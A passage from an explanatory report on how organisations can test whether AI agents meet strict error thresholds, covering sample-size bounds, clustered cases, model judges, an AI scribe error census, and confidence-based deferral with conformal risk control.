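| Qwen3.5-35B (35 billion) | 34% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (122 billion) | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (397 billion) | 53% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (unpublished) | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off (unpublished) | 30% | 60% |

Tools helped the three strongest models and hurt the two smaller ones. Dou and colleagues argue that a harness gives a model access to tools but not the judgement to use them, so a weak model works harder to reach the same wrong answer. Their figures suggest that slowness also played a part. Each task had a ten-minute limit, and a model that ran out of time got no marks. In this harness, the openly available models timed out in about 25% of trials, compared with under 2% for the commercial ones. A firm willing to wait half an hour for a tax calculation might see a smaller drop in scores.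 Most of the agent scores are multiples of one thirty-fifth, which suggests about 35 tax calculations per model, so differences of ten points may be due to chance.

The pattern also reversed on questions with a fixed set of answers. Qwen3.5-35B scored higher as an agent, improving from 0.74 to 0.83 on yes-or-no questions about tax law and from 0.48 to 0.72 on predicting the outcome of immigration appeals. These scores run from 0 to 1 and give each possible answer equal weight. Working out a filing deadline is more like the tax calculations, because the agent must find the right rule, notice any exceptions and get an exact result. The study tested no models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, so the small models that some lawyers run on their laptops could well do worse.

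The harness made as much difference as the model. Qwen3.5-35B calculated 11% of the tax bills correctly in Terminus-KIRA and 37% in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. Qwen3.5-397B did better in Terminus-KIRA, with 77% correct against 51% in Claude Code. A firm that switches harnesses therefore has to test again, even if the model and the rules stay the same.

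## Testing whether a system meets the threshold

The clinic tolerates one error in 1,000 renewals of heart drugs. If its agent handles 500 test renewals without an error, that isn't enough to show that it meets this limit, because an agent that errs in 0.2% of renewals, twice the limit, would have a 37% chance of the same perfect score. To show that an agent meets a strict threshold, the clinic needs far more cases than most published tests contain.

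### The procedure

1. Define an error in writing, precisely enough that two reviewers would count the same ones.
2. Draw cases at random from the work the agent will do.
3. Fix the threshold and the number of cases before seeing any results.
4. Run the exact system that will go live, and count every failure, including crashes and timeouts.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate, and accept the agent only if the bound is below the threshold.

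*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a procedure of this kind for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The paper does not test any system, but its definition of an error is a useful example. A critical value counts as wrong if it is missing, is attached to the wrong company or period, or has the wrong sign or currency.

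People often skip the second step and test on hard cases instead. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to decide whether to accept a system. In a classic study of nine large IBM programs, about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Hard cases help developers find faults, but they can't show how often the agent will fail at the clinic.

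The mix of cases can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. Zhao cites two reading tests on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. Its accuracy would be about 87% if nine tenths of an organisation's work resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, and about 59% if those proportions were reversed. The wording of requests matters too. In another study that Zhao cites, changing only the prompt's format moved the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model by up to 76 percentage points. The clinic should therefore test with requests as its staff write them, including "renew her usual digoxin".

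### How many error-free cases are enough

If an agent's error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it gets them all right, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this result, called the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

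If a system makes no errors on 500 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 0.6%, six times the clinic's limit. Lowering the bound to the limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 error-free cases.

If the agent makes one error, the clinic has to find the p at which the chance of zero or one errors is 5%. The answer is about 4.74/n, so the test needs about 4,750 cases. The same method works for any number of errors. Statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson bound, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a proof. These are the numbers for the illustrative thresholds used earlier:

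| Decision | Threshold | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a skin cream | 4.8% | 60 | 100 |
| Pay a supplier's usual account | 0.9% | 330 | 530 |
| Renew a heart drug that the kidneys clear | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| Pay a newly changed account | 0.06% | 5,000 | 7,900 |
| Enter a filing deadline | 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 |

The clinic can afford to check 3,000 renewals, which would cost about $30,000 if checking one takes as much of a doctor's time as deciding one. A law firm would struggle to collect 30,000 past deadlines with verified answers, so it probably can't show by testing alone that an agent is fit to enter deadlines unsupervised.

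An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still probably fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the clinic would have to plan for about 19,000 cases and allow up to 12 errors. If the agent has to meet several limits, for example on drug, dose and allergies, each limit needs a stricter test. Lonkar suggests dividing the 5% risk of a false pass among them. With five limits, each gets 1%, and the number of error-free cases required for each rises from 3,000 to about 4,600.

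### Many questions about few patients

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but questions about the same patient usually aren't. If the memory system misfiled one patient's hospital letter, the agent may wrongly answer every question that depends on it.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per patient and r is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between patients. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. If patients have unequal numbers of questions, the average is a reasonable value for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

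In MedMemoryBench, Wang and colleagues asked 1,939 questions about 20 simulated patients, or about 97 per patient. If r is 0.05, the design effect is 5.8 and the effective sample is about 330. A perfect score would then put an upper bound of about 0.9% on the error rate, compared with 0.15% if the questions were treated as independent. Adding questions would hardly help, because with 20 patients and this r the effective sample cannot exceed 20/0.05, or 400. Other clinical memory tests have the same weakness. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) uses two sets of 400 questions, one about 20 patients and the other about 43.

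The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and r can be far from it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured r at about 0.035 for programming tasks from the same code repository and 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template. At those values, MedMemoryBench's questions would be equivalent to about 445 and 27 independent questions, respectively. Qiu also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on repeated draws of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% confidence interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

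The clinic has to calculate r for the errors themselves, because r depends on what is being estimated. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data gave as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A test with no errors gives no estimate of r, because there are no errors to compare between patients. Qiu solves this by taking r from earlier results. On the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system well, and results from three did nearly as well.

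Testing one renewal from each of 3,000 patients is simpler. With ten renewals per patient and an r of 0.05, the clinic would need 4,350 renewals from 435 patients. A small practice may have to pool its cases with those of other practices.

### The scribe census

The number of errors a test finds also depends on who or what counts them. The best evidence is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of AI scribes, which are products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The researchers gave 142 consultations to three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

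A language model read every note 12 times, 11 times for a specific type of error and once for any other error. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of those, and a third model settled disagreements. They confirmed 618 findings, which amount to roughly 265 distinct errors because several readings often found the same one. At least one confirmed error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

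The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note halved a paracetamol dose. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In 93 findings the scribe invented the patient's name or sex, and in 42 it recorded a physical examination that never happened, sometimes after a telephone call. Of the 617 findings graded on a written clinical scale, 476 could plausibly have affected treatment or safety.

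The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many real clinics would have supplied names and dates. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate was 21.3% for one product and 40.4% and 42.3% for the others, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because the first received transcripts and the others received audio.

They then changed the review standard for 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 proposed errors. The strict instruction was to reject any proposed error that the reviewing model could defensibly reject. The lenient one was to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

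| Review standard | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model alone, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Full panel, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model alone, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Harsher model alone, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same model, reviewing the same notes, went from flagging 28% of them to flagging 97%. Replacing the reviewing model while keeping the strict instruction doubled the share flagged. If a buyer compared one vendor's 28% with another's 55%, the difference might come only from the reviewers.

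Neither end of the range is the true rate. Two clinicians, one of them an author, upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed findings they checked. They also judged all 13 rejected findings they checked to be real errors, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items overall, so they may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

The clinic derived its 0.1% threshold from errors that do about $10,000 of harm, so those are the errors its test should count. A reviewer told to reject anything debatable would fail the agent for untidy wording, and a lenient one might let a dangerous omission through.

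The census also used no real patients and no human-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether the scribes do worse than doctors. Fox and colleagues ran their review only once. They work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though they released all the prompts and findings.

### When a model marks the answers

A clinic with 3,000 cases will probably want to use a language model to mark them. If the model detects only a share s of the agent's errors and finds none in n cases, the upper bound on the agent's true error rate is about 3/(n × s). A model that misses half of the errors therefore doubles the number of cases needed for the same bound.

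Omissions are the worst problem for model judges, because a missing fact, such as an allergy, leaves no text for them to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight judge designs would score the flawed note lower in pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was a false or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

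The judge did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. At that catch rate, the clinic would need about 8,100 notes with no confirmed omission to reach a 0.1% bound, and someone would have to dismiss about 500 false alarms.

Asking the same model judge to rate an item repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Two different judgements can also be hard to reconcile. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a model judge marked 82.2% of a memory system's answers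 on LongMemEval-S as correct, although a model found the retrieved notes sufficient to answer only 65% of the questions. Either the system often guessed correctly or at least one of the judgements was too often wrong.

The answer key can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes based on the same recorded and simulated consultations and found that every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 7 to 11 discrepancies per note. If the key is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect agent will appear to make errors in 1% of cases, which is ten times the clinic's tolerable rate.

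For doses, dates and account numbers, software can compare the agent's output exactly with the current record, without a judge. For everything else, two people should write the answers independently and settle their differences, as Lonkar recommends for critical values. If a model does the first marking, people should also recheck a random sample of the answers it passed, because rechecking only those it flagged would not reveal the errors it missed.

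### Differences between runs

An agent can get the same case right on one run and wrong on the next, so a single test run can mislead. In IBM's experiment, the result changed between identical runs for about 32 of 168 tasks. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether an 8-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests, and found that a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of the requests. With three answers, agreement rose to 95%.

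The clinic doesn't need to run each renewal 20 times. The agent will handle each one only once in use, so a single run on each of 3,000 patients already includes the variation between runs in the right proportion. Running 300 renewals ten times each also gives 3,000 results, but they are much less informative because the cases repeat. A smaller, separate batch of repeated runs is still worthwhile for finding the kinds of case on which the agent's answers vary.

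Averages matter when an organisation compares two systems. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends that developers report the mean, the spread and a confidence interval over repeated runs. In its hypothetical example, a model averages 0.33 over 100 runs, although one run scores 0.66 and the best of ten scores 0.93. A developer who can choose which run to publish could therefore make the model look much better than its average.

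### Severe errors, subgroups and rare disasters

Weighting errors by severity helps to rank systems, but a system with a low average error rate can still make severe errors too often. Suppose the company's agent reads 20 fields from each invoice and makes mistakes only in the bank account number, which it gets wrong 1% of the time. Its average error rate per field is 0.05%, within a 0.1% limit, yet one payment in 100 goes to the wrong account. Giving the account number more weight reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, a system can score higher than another while being worse on a critical item. Each kind of severe error therefore needs its own limit and upper bound.

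Groups of cases need separate error bounds too. Li and colleagues' overall score of 82.2% includes 92.9% on one type of single-session question and 30.0% on questions about the user's preferences. All the scores in the preference column are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that there were only 30 preference questions. If patients with failing kidneys make up 5% of heart-drug renewals, a random sample of 3,000 renewals will include about 150 for these patients. Even if the system makes no errors on those 150, the upper bound on its error rate for this group is still 2%.

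The clinic should therefore test extra cases from such groups and then weight the results by how common each group is. Suppose it tests 3,000 renewals for patients with failing kidneys and 3,000 for everyone else, and finds six errors, all in the first group. The raw error rate is 0.1%, and the weighted estimate for all renewals is 0.01%. But the agent fails for the kidney patients, the group where errors matter most, because its error rate for them is 0.2%.

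Random testing can't rule out rare disasters. To show that an agent makes a fatal error in no more than one renewal in a million, the clinic would need three million renewals without a fatal error, which would take 60 years at 50,000 a year. Kaur calculates that if a system fails either once in 100,000 trials or half that often, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds that it has the higher rate.

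Testing the dangerous situation directly is more efficient. Suppose one renewal in 2,000 is for a patient whose kidneys have just failed. If the agent handles 3,000 such cases without an error, it errs in at most 0.1% of them, or about one in two million of all renewals. This calculation requires knowing how common the situation is and using test cases that resemble real ones. It also covers only dangers that somebody thought of, so the clinic has to guard against the rest by limiting what the agent can do.

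### When an old result no longer counts

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. Zhao defines the configuration to include the model, its instructions, the retrieval system, the filters and the way the service routes requests. Lonkar would require requalifying the system after a change to any part of it, even the rule that converts dates. A cloud provider may change some of these parts without telling its customers, so the contract should fix the version or require notice of changes.

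An agent's accuracy can fall as its memory fills, so the test should include memory stores as full as the agent's will be by the next scheduled test. Monitoring during use has to detect changes between tests.

Each retest needs fresh cases, because developers who adjust the agent's instructions after seeing its errors will fix those particular errors, and its next score on the same cases will overstate its accuracy. Even with fresh cases, repeated testing makes it more likely that an agent will pass by luck. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of making no errors on 3,000 cases, but a 64% chance of at least one error-free run in 20 attempts. An organisation should ask how many tests came before the one it is looking at.

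### Claims to refuse from a vendor

NHS England's guidance on AI scribes requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate. A buyer should refuse the following claims as evidence that a system meets a threshold:

- "No errors in testing", without the number of cases.
- An accuracy figure based on thousands of questions, without the number of patients, clients or suppliers they concern.
- An error rate without the definition of an error and the instructions given to the reviewers. Fox and colleagues found that one vendor's published 90.2% for capturing information counted an omission only if it was major or critical.
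- A benchmark score presented as the accuracy to expect in the buyer's own work.
- A score from a model judge, if no person has checked a sample of the answers it passed.
- The best of several runs, or a result from an earlier version of the product.
- An overall average offered in place of results for the riskiest cases.

An acceptable claim is much narrower, for example: "Version 4.2 made no dose errors in 3,000 heart-drug renewals, each for a different patient and drawn at random from three named clinics. Two doctors checked every case. The error rate is therefore below 0.1% with 95% confidence."

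Buyers can also run their own tests. Anyone may reuse the method of the scribe census, whose model calls cost about $530. A run on 115 notes gave an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. That is narrow enough to reject a vendor's claim of 5% under the same standard, but too wide to choose between two products ten percentage points apart.

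## Choosing which cases the agent may decide alone

An agent whose error rate across all heart-drug renewals exceeds the clinic's threshold may still be accurate enough on some of them. In selective decision-making, the agent gives each case a confidence score, decides the cases that reach a cut-off, and defers the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the agent decides. The clinic's threshold then applies to the error rate among those cases, because nobody else will check them.

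The clinic can calculate in advance the smallest share of cases it will have to defer to people. Suppose the agent is wrong in a share μ of all cases, and the highest acceptable error rate among the cases it decides alone is α. At best, every deferred case is one the agent would have got wrong. If it defers a share d, the error rate among the rest is then (μ − d)/(1 − d), which equals α when d = (μ − α)/(1 − α). Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that no method can defer less and still meet the threshold. To reach 0.1%, an agent that is wrong in 27% of cases has to defer at least 26.9% of them. A weaker model therefore leaves more work for people. When the task was to pick out names in news text with a 10% threshold, a 3-billion-parameter model had to defer at least 35.6% of cases and a 72-billion-parameter model at least 15.6%.

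Real systems defer far more than this minimum because their confidence scores rank cases imperfectly. Kotte measured how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was only about 0.5 to 0.6 on most tasks when the scores came from the model's word probabilities. It was 0.60 to 0.82 when they came from asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agreed.

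### What a stricter cut-off buys

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral on 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. Its agent, Decision2Care, writes no text. At each step, a model called Jev (size not stated) gives a probability for every option, such as which test to order next, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. After the work-up, Jev is asked whether the proposed diagnosis is the patient's principal one, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the confidence score.

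| Cases kept | Coverage | Wrong diagnoses kept | Accuracy among kept | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 546 | 100% | 71 | 87.0% | 10.4% to 16.1% |
| The 382 most confident | 70.0% | 19 | 95.0% | 3.2% to 7.6% |
| Confidence of 0.70 or more (269) | 49.3% | 4 | 98.5% | 0.6% to 3.8% |
| Confidence of 0.80 or more (148) | 27.1% | 1 | 99.3% | 0.1% to 3.7% |
| Largest set with no errors (69) | 12.6% | 0 | 100% | 0% to 5.3% |

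Raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.80 reduced coverage by almost half but hardly changed the upper end of the interval, because keeping fewer cases left less evidence about their error rate. The evidence is weakest for the error-free set, whose true error rate could still be about 5% despite having the best score. A hospital also couldn't have picked that set in advance, because finding it required knowing which diagnoses were wrong.

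At 0.70, the agent deferred 277 cases, including 210 it had diagnosed correctly. Doctors would review about three correct diagnoses for every wrong one. With a perfect confidence score, the agent would have reached the same accuracy by deferring only 11.7% of cases.

The overall figure also depends heavily on one disease. Of the 269 kept cases, 130 were appendicitis, and the agent got all of them right. It made four errors in the other 139, a rate of 2.9%. Three of these errors were in cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), where accuracy among kept cases was 94.9%. A hospital with a smaller share of appendicitis cases would have a higher error rate at the same cut-off.

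Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, a language-model agent that works up each case five times and uses the agreement between its diagnoses as its confidence. In this table, the cut-off is 0.70 for Decision2Care and 0.90 for MIRA-v2.

| System (parameters) | Coverage | Accuracy among kept | Errors kept | Errors in its 269 most confident cases | Largest error-free set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
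| Decision2Care with Jev (not stated) | 49.3% | 98.5% | 4 of 71 | 4 | 12.6% |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion) | 54.9% | 96.0% | 12 of 69 | 9 | none |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 (754 billion) | 62.8% | 98.0% | 7 of 53 | 5 | none |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 (unpublished) | 59.0% | 98.4% | 5 of 46 | 3 | 18.1% |

At equal coverage, the systems differ by only a handful of cases, too few to establish which is safest. The table does show that high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. With GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5, some wrong diagnoses had the highest agreement score, so no cut-off could separate them from the correct ones. Agreement was also useless for Decision2Care, which gave the same diagnosis in all five runs for 451 of the 546 patients, whether that diagnosis was right or wrong. An organisation therefore has to test a confidence measure on the agent it will deploy.

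### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

Bao and colleagues chose 0.70 because it kept about half the cases, and they note that a hospital would have to validate a cut-off on its own patients. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced, is a method for choosing one with a statistical guarantee:

1. Collect n past cases with known answers that nobody used to build the agent.
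2. For each possible cut-off, count the cases k that the agent would keep and get wrong.
3. Use the lowest cut-off at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target.

The 1 added to the numerator is the next, unseen case, counted as an error. If that case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so the chance that it is a kept error is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 10,000 past renewals and a target of 0.1%, the clinic could accept up to nine kept errors. Even with no kept errors, it would need at least 999 cases to meet that target.

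That is a third of the 3,000 error-free cases the clinic's acceptance test required, because this guarantee is weaker. The guarantee is an average over both the past cases an organisation might have drawn and the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many clinics followed the procedure, their average error rate would be within the target, but some would draw lucky samples and set too loose a cut-off. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) makes the same point about its own error bound.

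The procedure also limits kept errors as a share of all cases, whereas the clinic cares about their share of kept cases. Nine kept errors in 10,000 renewals meet the target, but if the agent kept only 4,000 renewals, its error rate on those is 0.23%. Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that rate, because the proof requires a measure of loss that never rises as the cut-off tightens. The error rate among kept cases can rise when a stricter cut-off removes correct ones.

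*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes methods that control the error rate among kept answers, some by calculating an upper confidence bound. Kotte's procedure, which uses such a bound, starts at a strict cut-off, calculates the bound for the kept cases, then loosens the cut-off a step and repeats. It stops at the first step where the bound exceeds the target. For the clinic, the strictest cut-off would have to keep about 3,000 renewals with no errors among them. If that cut-off keeps 40% of cases, the clinic would need 7,500 past renewals.

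Kotte tried this on 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target error rate, using six models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and targets of 5% to 20%. Even with the most effective of three bounds, Kotte found an acceptable cut-off in only 80 combinations (11%), all of which met their targets on new cases. Most of the others failed because the model was wrong too often to begin with. The targets were all at least 50 times looser than the clinic's.

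### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones. When Kotte set cut-offs on earlier documents and applied them to later ones, they missed the target error rate in 15 of 25 tests. When the new cases came from a different dataset, they missed it in 14 of 16. A method that adjusts the cut-off as errors come in reduced the misses on later documents to 1 of 25, but it still failed on 14 of the 16 transfers to a different dataset. In those transfers, the models were wrong at least 40% of the time and the target was 10%, so even a perfect method would have had to defer at least a third of the cases to a person.

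Adjusting the cut-off also requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Kotte proves that if an organisation learns the right answer only for kept cases, no method that keeps any cases can guarantee the target against every possible change. A clinic, by contrast, usually has answers only for the deferred renewals, because its doctors decide those while the kept ones go straight to the pharmacy. It needs answers for both, so it also has to check a sample of the renewals the agent decided alone.

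A change to the model has the same effect as a change in the cases. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that hosts an 8-billion-parameter medical model, retrains it weekly on its own records and must keep faulty answers to at most 5% of those it releases. Each retraining changes the confidence scores, so last month's cut-off no longer corresponds to the same error rate. Their method accumulates evidence that each candidate cut-off meets the limit, releases nothing until at least one has enough evidence, and then uses the loosest that qualifies. Of the ten methods they compared, only this one stayed within the error limit and still released answers in every test.

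The guarantee depends on an automatic check of each answer, such as a dose limit, a list of drugs that must not be taken together, or a search for the cited case, and it covers only what that check can detect. Between 5% and 34% of answers from the specialist models in the study failed such checks. If a check is fast enough to run before an answer is released, software can also block any answer that fails.

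### Asking for the missing fact

An agent's confidence is sometimes low only because a fact is missing, and the agent could ask for that fact before deferring. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models can recognize these cases. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients, for a total of 200 situations, without telling it how much was missing. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item, or defer to a clinician.

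| Model (parameters) | Decided | Asked | Deferred | Asked when it already had everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (27 billion) | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (unpublished) | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (unpublished) | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked less often as the evidence grew, from 80% of the time to 50% when there was nothing left to learn. Gemini decided 92% of the time both with three quarters of the evidence and with all of it. An organisation that changes models will therefore change how many cases reach its staff, even if its instructions stay the same.

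Yang and Wu then gave Qwen the same situations with only two choices, to decide or to abstain.

| Qwen's choices | Decided alone | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide or abstain | 68.5% | 52.5% | 16.0% | 23.4% |
| Decide, ask or defer | 54.0% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 27.8% |

The option to ask for more evidence reduced correct decisions by a quarter and prevented hardly any wrong ones. When Qwen already had all the evidence, it made fewer wrong decisions with this option than without it (4% against 18%), but largely because it asked for evidence that didn't exist.

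In the 105 situations where Qwen asked a question and got an answer, it then made 46 correct diagnoses and 25 wrong ones, and deferred the other 34. Deferring all 105 would have avoided the wrong diagnoses but saved no work. Even ignoring the burden of the question, asking is better than deferring only if the harm from a wrong decision is less than 1.8 times the benefit of a correct one (46/25). The assumed ratio was 20 for a skin cream and 1,000 for the heart drug, so deferring is much better in both cases.

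Qwen decided more often after seeing an item it had picked than after a random one (67.6% against 57.1%), but its accuracy when it decided was about the same (64.8% against 66.7%). The test allowed only one question per case, and a longer exchange might do better. For routine work, though, the organisation already knows which facts a decision needs. Software can block a digoxin renewal that lacks a recent kidney result, without relying on the model to detect the gap.

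### Confidence that stays high when accuracy falls

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer AI products 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict, the legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Ten of the scenarios depended on a 2018 amendment that made courts much more willing to order a party to perform a contract.

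| Product | Correct (of 60) | Correct on the amended law (of 10) | Mean stated confidence | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Errors that a cut-off at 9 would defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 88.3% | 7 | 9.4 | 6.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 76.7% | 6 | 8.8 | 15.0% | 5 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 68.3% | 5 | 9.1 | 31.7% | 0 of 19 |

On ordinary questions about offer and acceptance, the products scored 8 to 10 out of 10. Their accuracy fell on the amended law, but their stated confidence stayed close to 9. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers and rated its confidence in each at 9 or more out of 10. Sending answers rated below 9 to a human would have caught none of these errors, so it could not have lowered the error rate among the answers left to Meta AI alone.

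In one scenario, Meta AI relied on a 2022 Supreme Court ruling about which contracts the amendment covers and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. The court had recalled that ruling in 2024. The prompt may have inflated the scores, since it included instructions to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. Ten scenarios are also too few to measure the drop precisely. But law firms often ask for a definite answer in their own prompts too, and this kind of error matters for an agent with a long memory because the old rule was once correct.

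### Why stale memory defeats a cut-off

A confidence score mostly reflects how well the answer fits the evidence the model has. If the search returns only an old note listing digoxin at 250 micrograms, the model assigns that dose a high probability because it fits the note perfectly. Five repeated runs agree because they all read the same note. A dose check also passes it, unless the check uses the current kidney result. The confidence score can fall only if the search returns the current dose as well.

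Suppose the clinic's agent is wrong in 2% of renewals, and half of these errors are misjudgements while the other half come from stale facts. A good cut-off might defer nearly all the misjudgements. But if answers based on stale facts score as high as correct ones, any cut-off defers the same proportion of each. The error rate among the cases the agent decides alone then stays near 1%, whether it decides 80% of cases or 10%, and that is ten times the limit for the heart drug.

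In an experiment close to this, Bao and colleagues repeated the work-ups with the patient's history withheld, and again with the decisive test results replaced by normal ones.

| Evidence | Accuracy, all cases | Coverage at 0.70 | Accuracy among kept | Chance that a correct diagnosis scores above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 86.5% | 49.7% | 98.4% | 0.83 |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% | 0.91 |
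| Decisive results replaced by normal ones | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% | 0.57 |

When evidence was missing, the agent deferred more cases, and its decisions on the rest were still reliable. When evidence was false but plausible, the agent's confidence barely distinguished its correct decisions from its wrong ones. The cut-off still led it to defer 96% of those cases, probably because the patient's history contradicted the altered results. An agent that works only from its own notes may have no other information to contradict an outdated note.

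One patient had recently had an inflamed gallbladder removed. From the patient's history alone, the model still put the probability of gallbladder inflammation at 0.89. A chest scan showed that the real cause of the symptoms was a blood clot in the lung. Decision2Care could order that scan, but an agent renewing a prescription orders no new tests, so it often acts on its first estimate.

Conformal risk control can expose the problem but doesn't solve it. If the past cases include stale facts at a realistic rate, the clinic will find that no cut-off meets its target. If the clinic sets the cut-off in the first month, when few facts have had time to change, it will find one that meets the target, but the guarantee will stop holding as facts in the memory go out of date.

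### Rules that ignore confidence

A fixed rule sends a case to a human reviewer based on the case's features, regardless of the model's confidence. It can use the amount of money, the class of drug, whether the action can be undone, or the age of the information behind it. Such rules work equally well whether the model's confidence in an error is high or low. However, they defer many easy cases and miss dangers that nobody foresaw. Fixed rules and confidence scores complement each other, since an unreadable scan may trigger no rule but still produce a low confidence score.

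The company can use the break-even formula to limit the size of payments its agent makes alone. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 payments to suppliers' usual accounts without an error, which puts its error rate below 0.3%. With the saving and recovery rate assumed earlier for such payments, automation breaks even at a payment of about $32,000. If the limit is $15,000, the company keeps about half the saving even on the largest payments. The limit should apply to each supplier's daily total. Otherwise, the agent could pay a supplier $42,000 in one day through three invoices of $14,000.

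A rule based on drug class or irreversibility sends every decision of that kind to a human reviewer until the organisation has enough test cases to show that the agent meets the threshold for those decisions. A company should apply such a rule to every payment to a newly changed account. Fraudsters write their e-mails to look genuine, so a model's judgement that an e-mail is genuine is weak evidence.

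The age limit on a remembered fact depends on how often such facts change. If one patient in five has a dose change each year and the memory system misses half of the changes, about 10% of its stored doses go out of date each year. At that rate, the heart drug's allowance of 0.02% per fact is used up in about 18 hours. If only one wrong fact in ten leads to a seriously wrong decision, the limit is a week. Either way, in practice the agent has to read the current record every time. For the skin cream, with a threshold of 4.8% spread over five facts, a note can be about five weeks old. The age must be counted from the date somebody last confirmed the fact, because a system that rewrites its notes can put a new date on an old dose.

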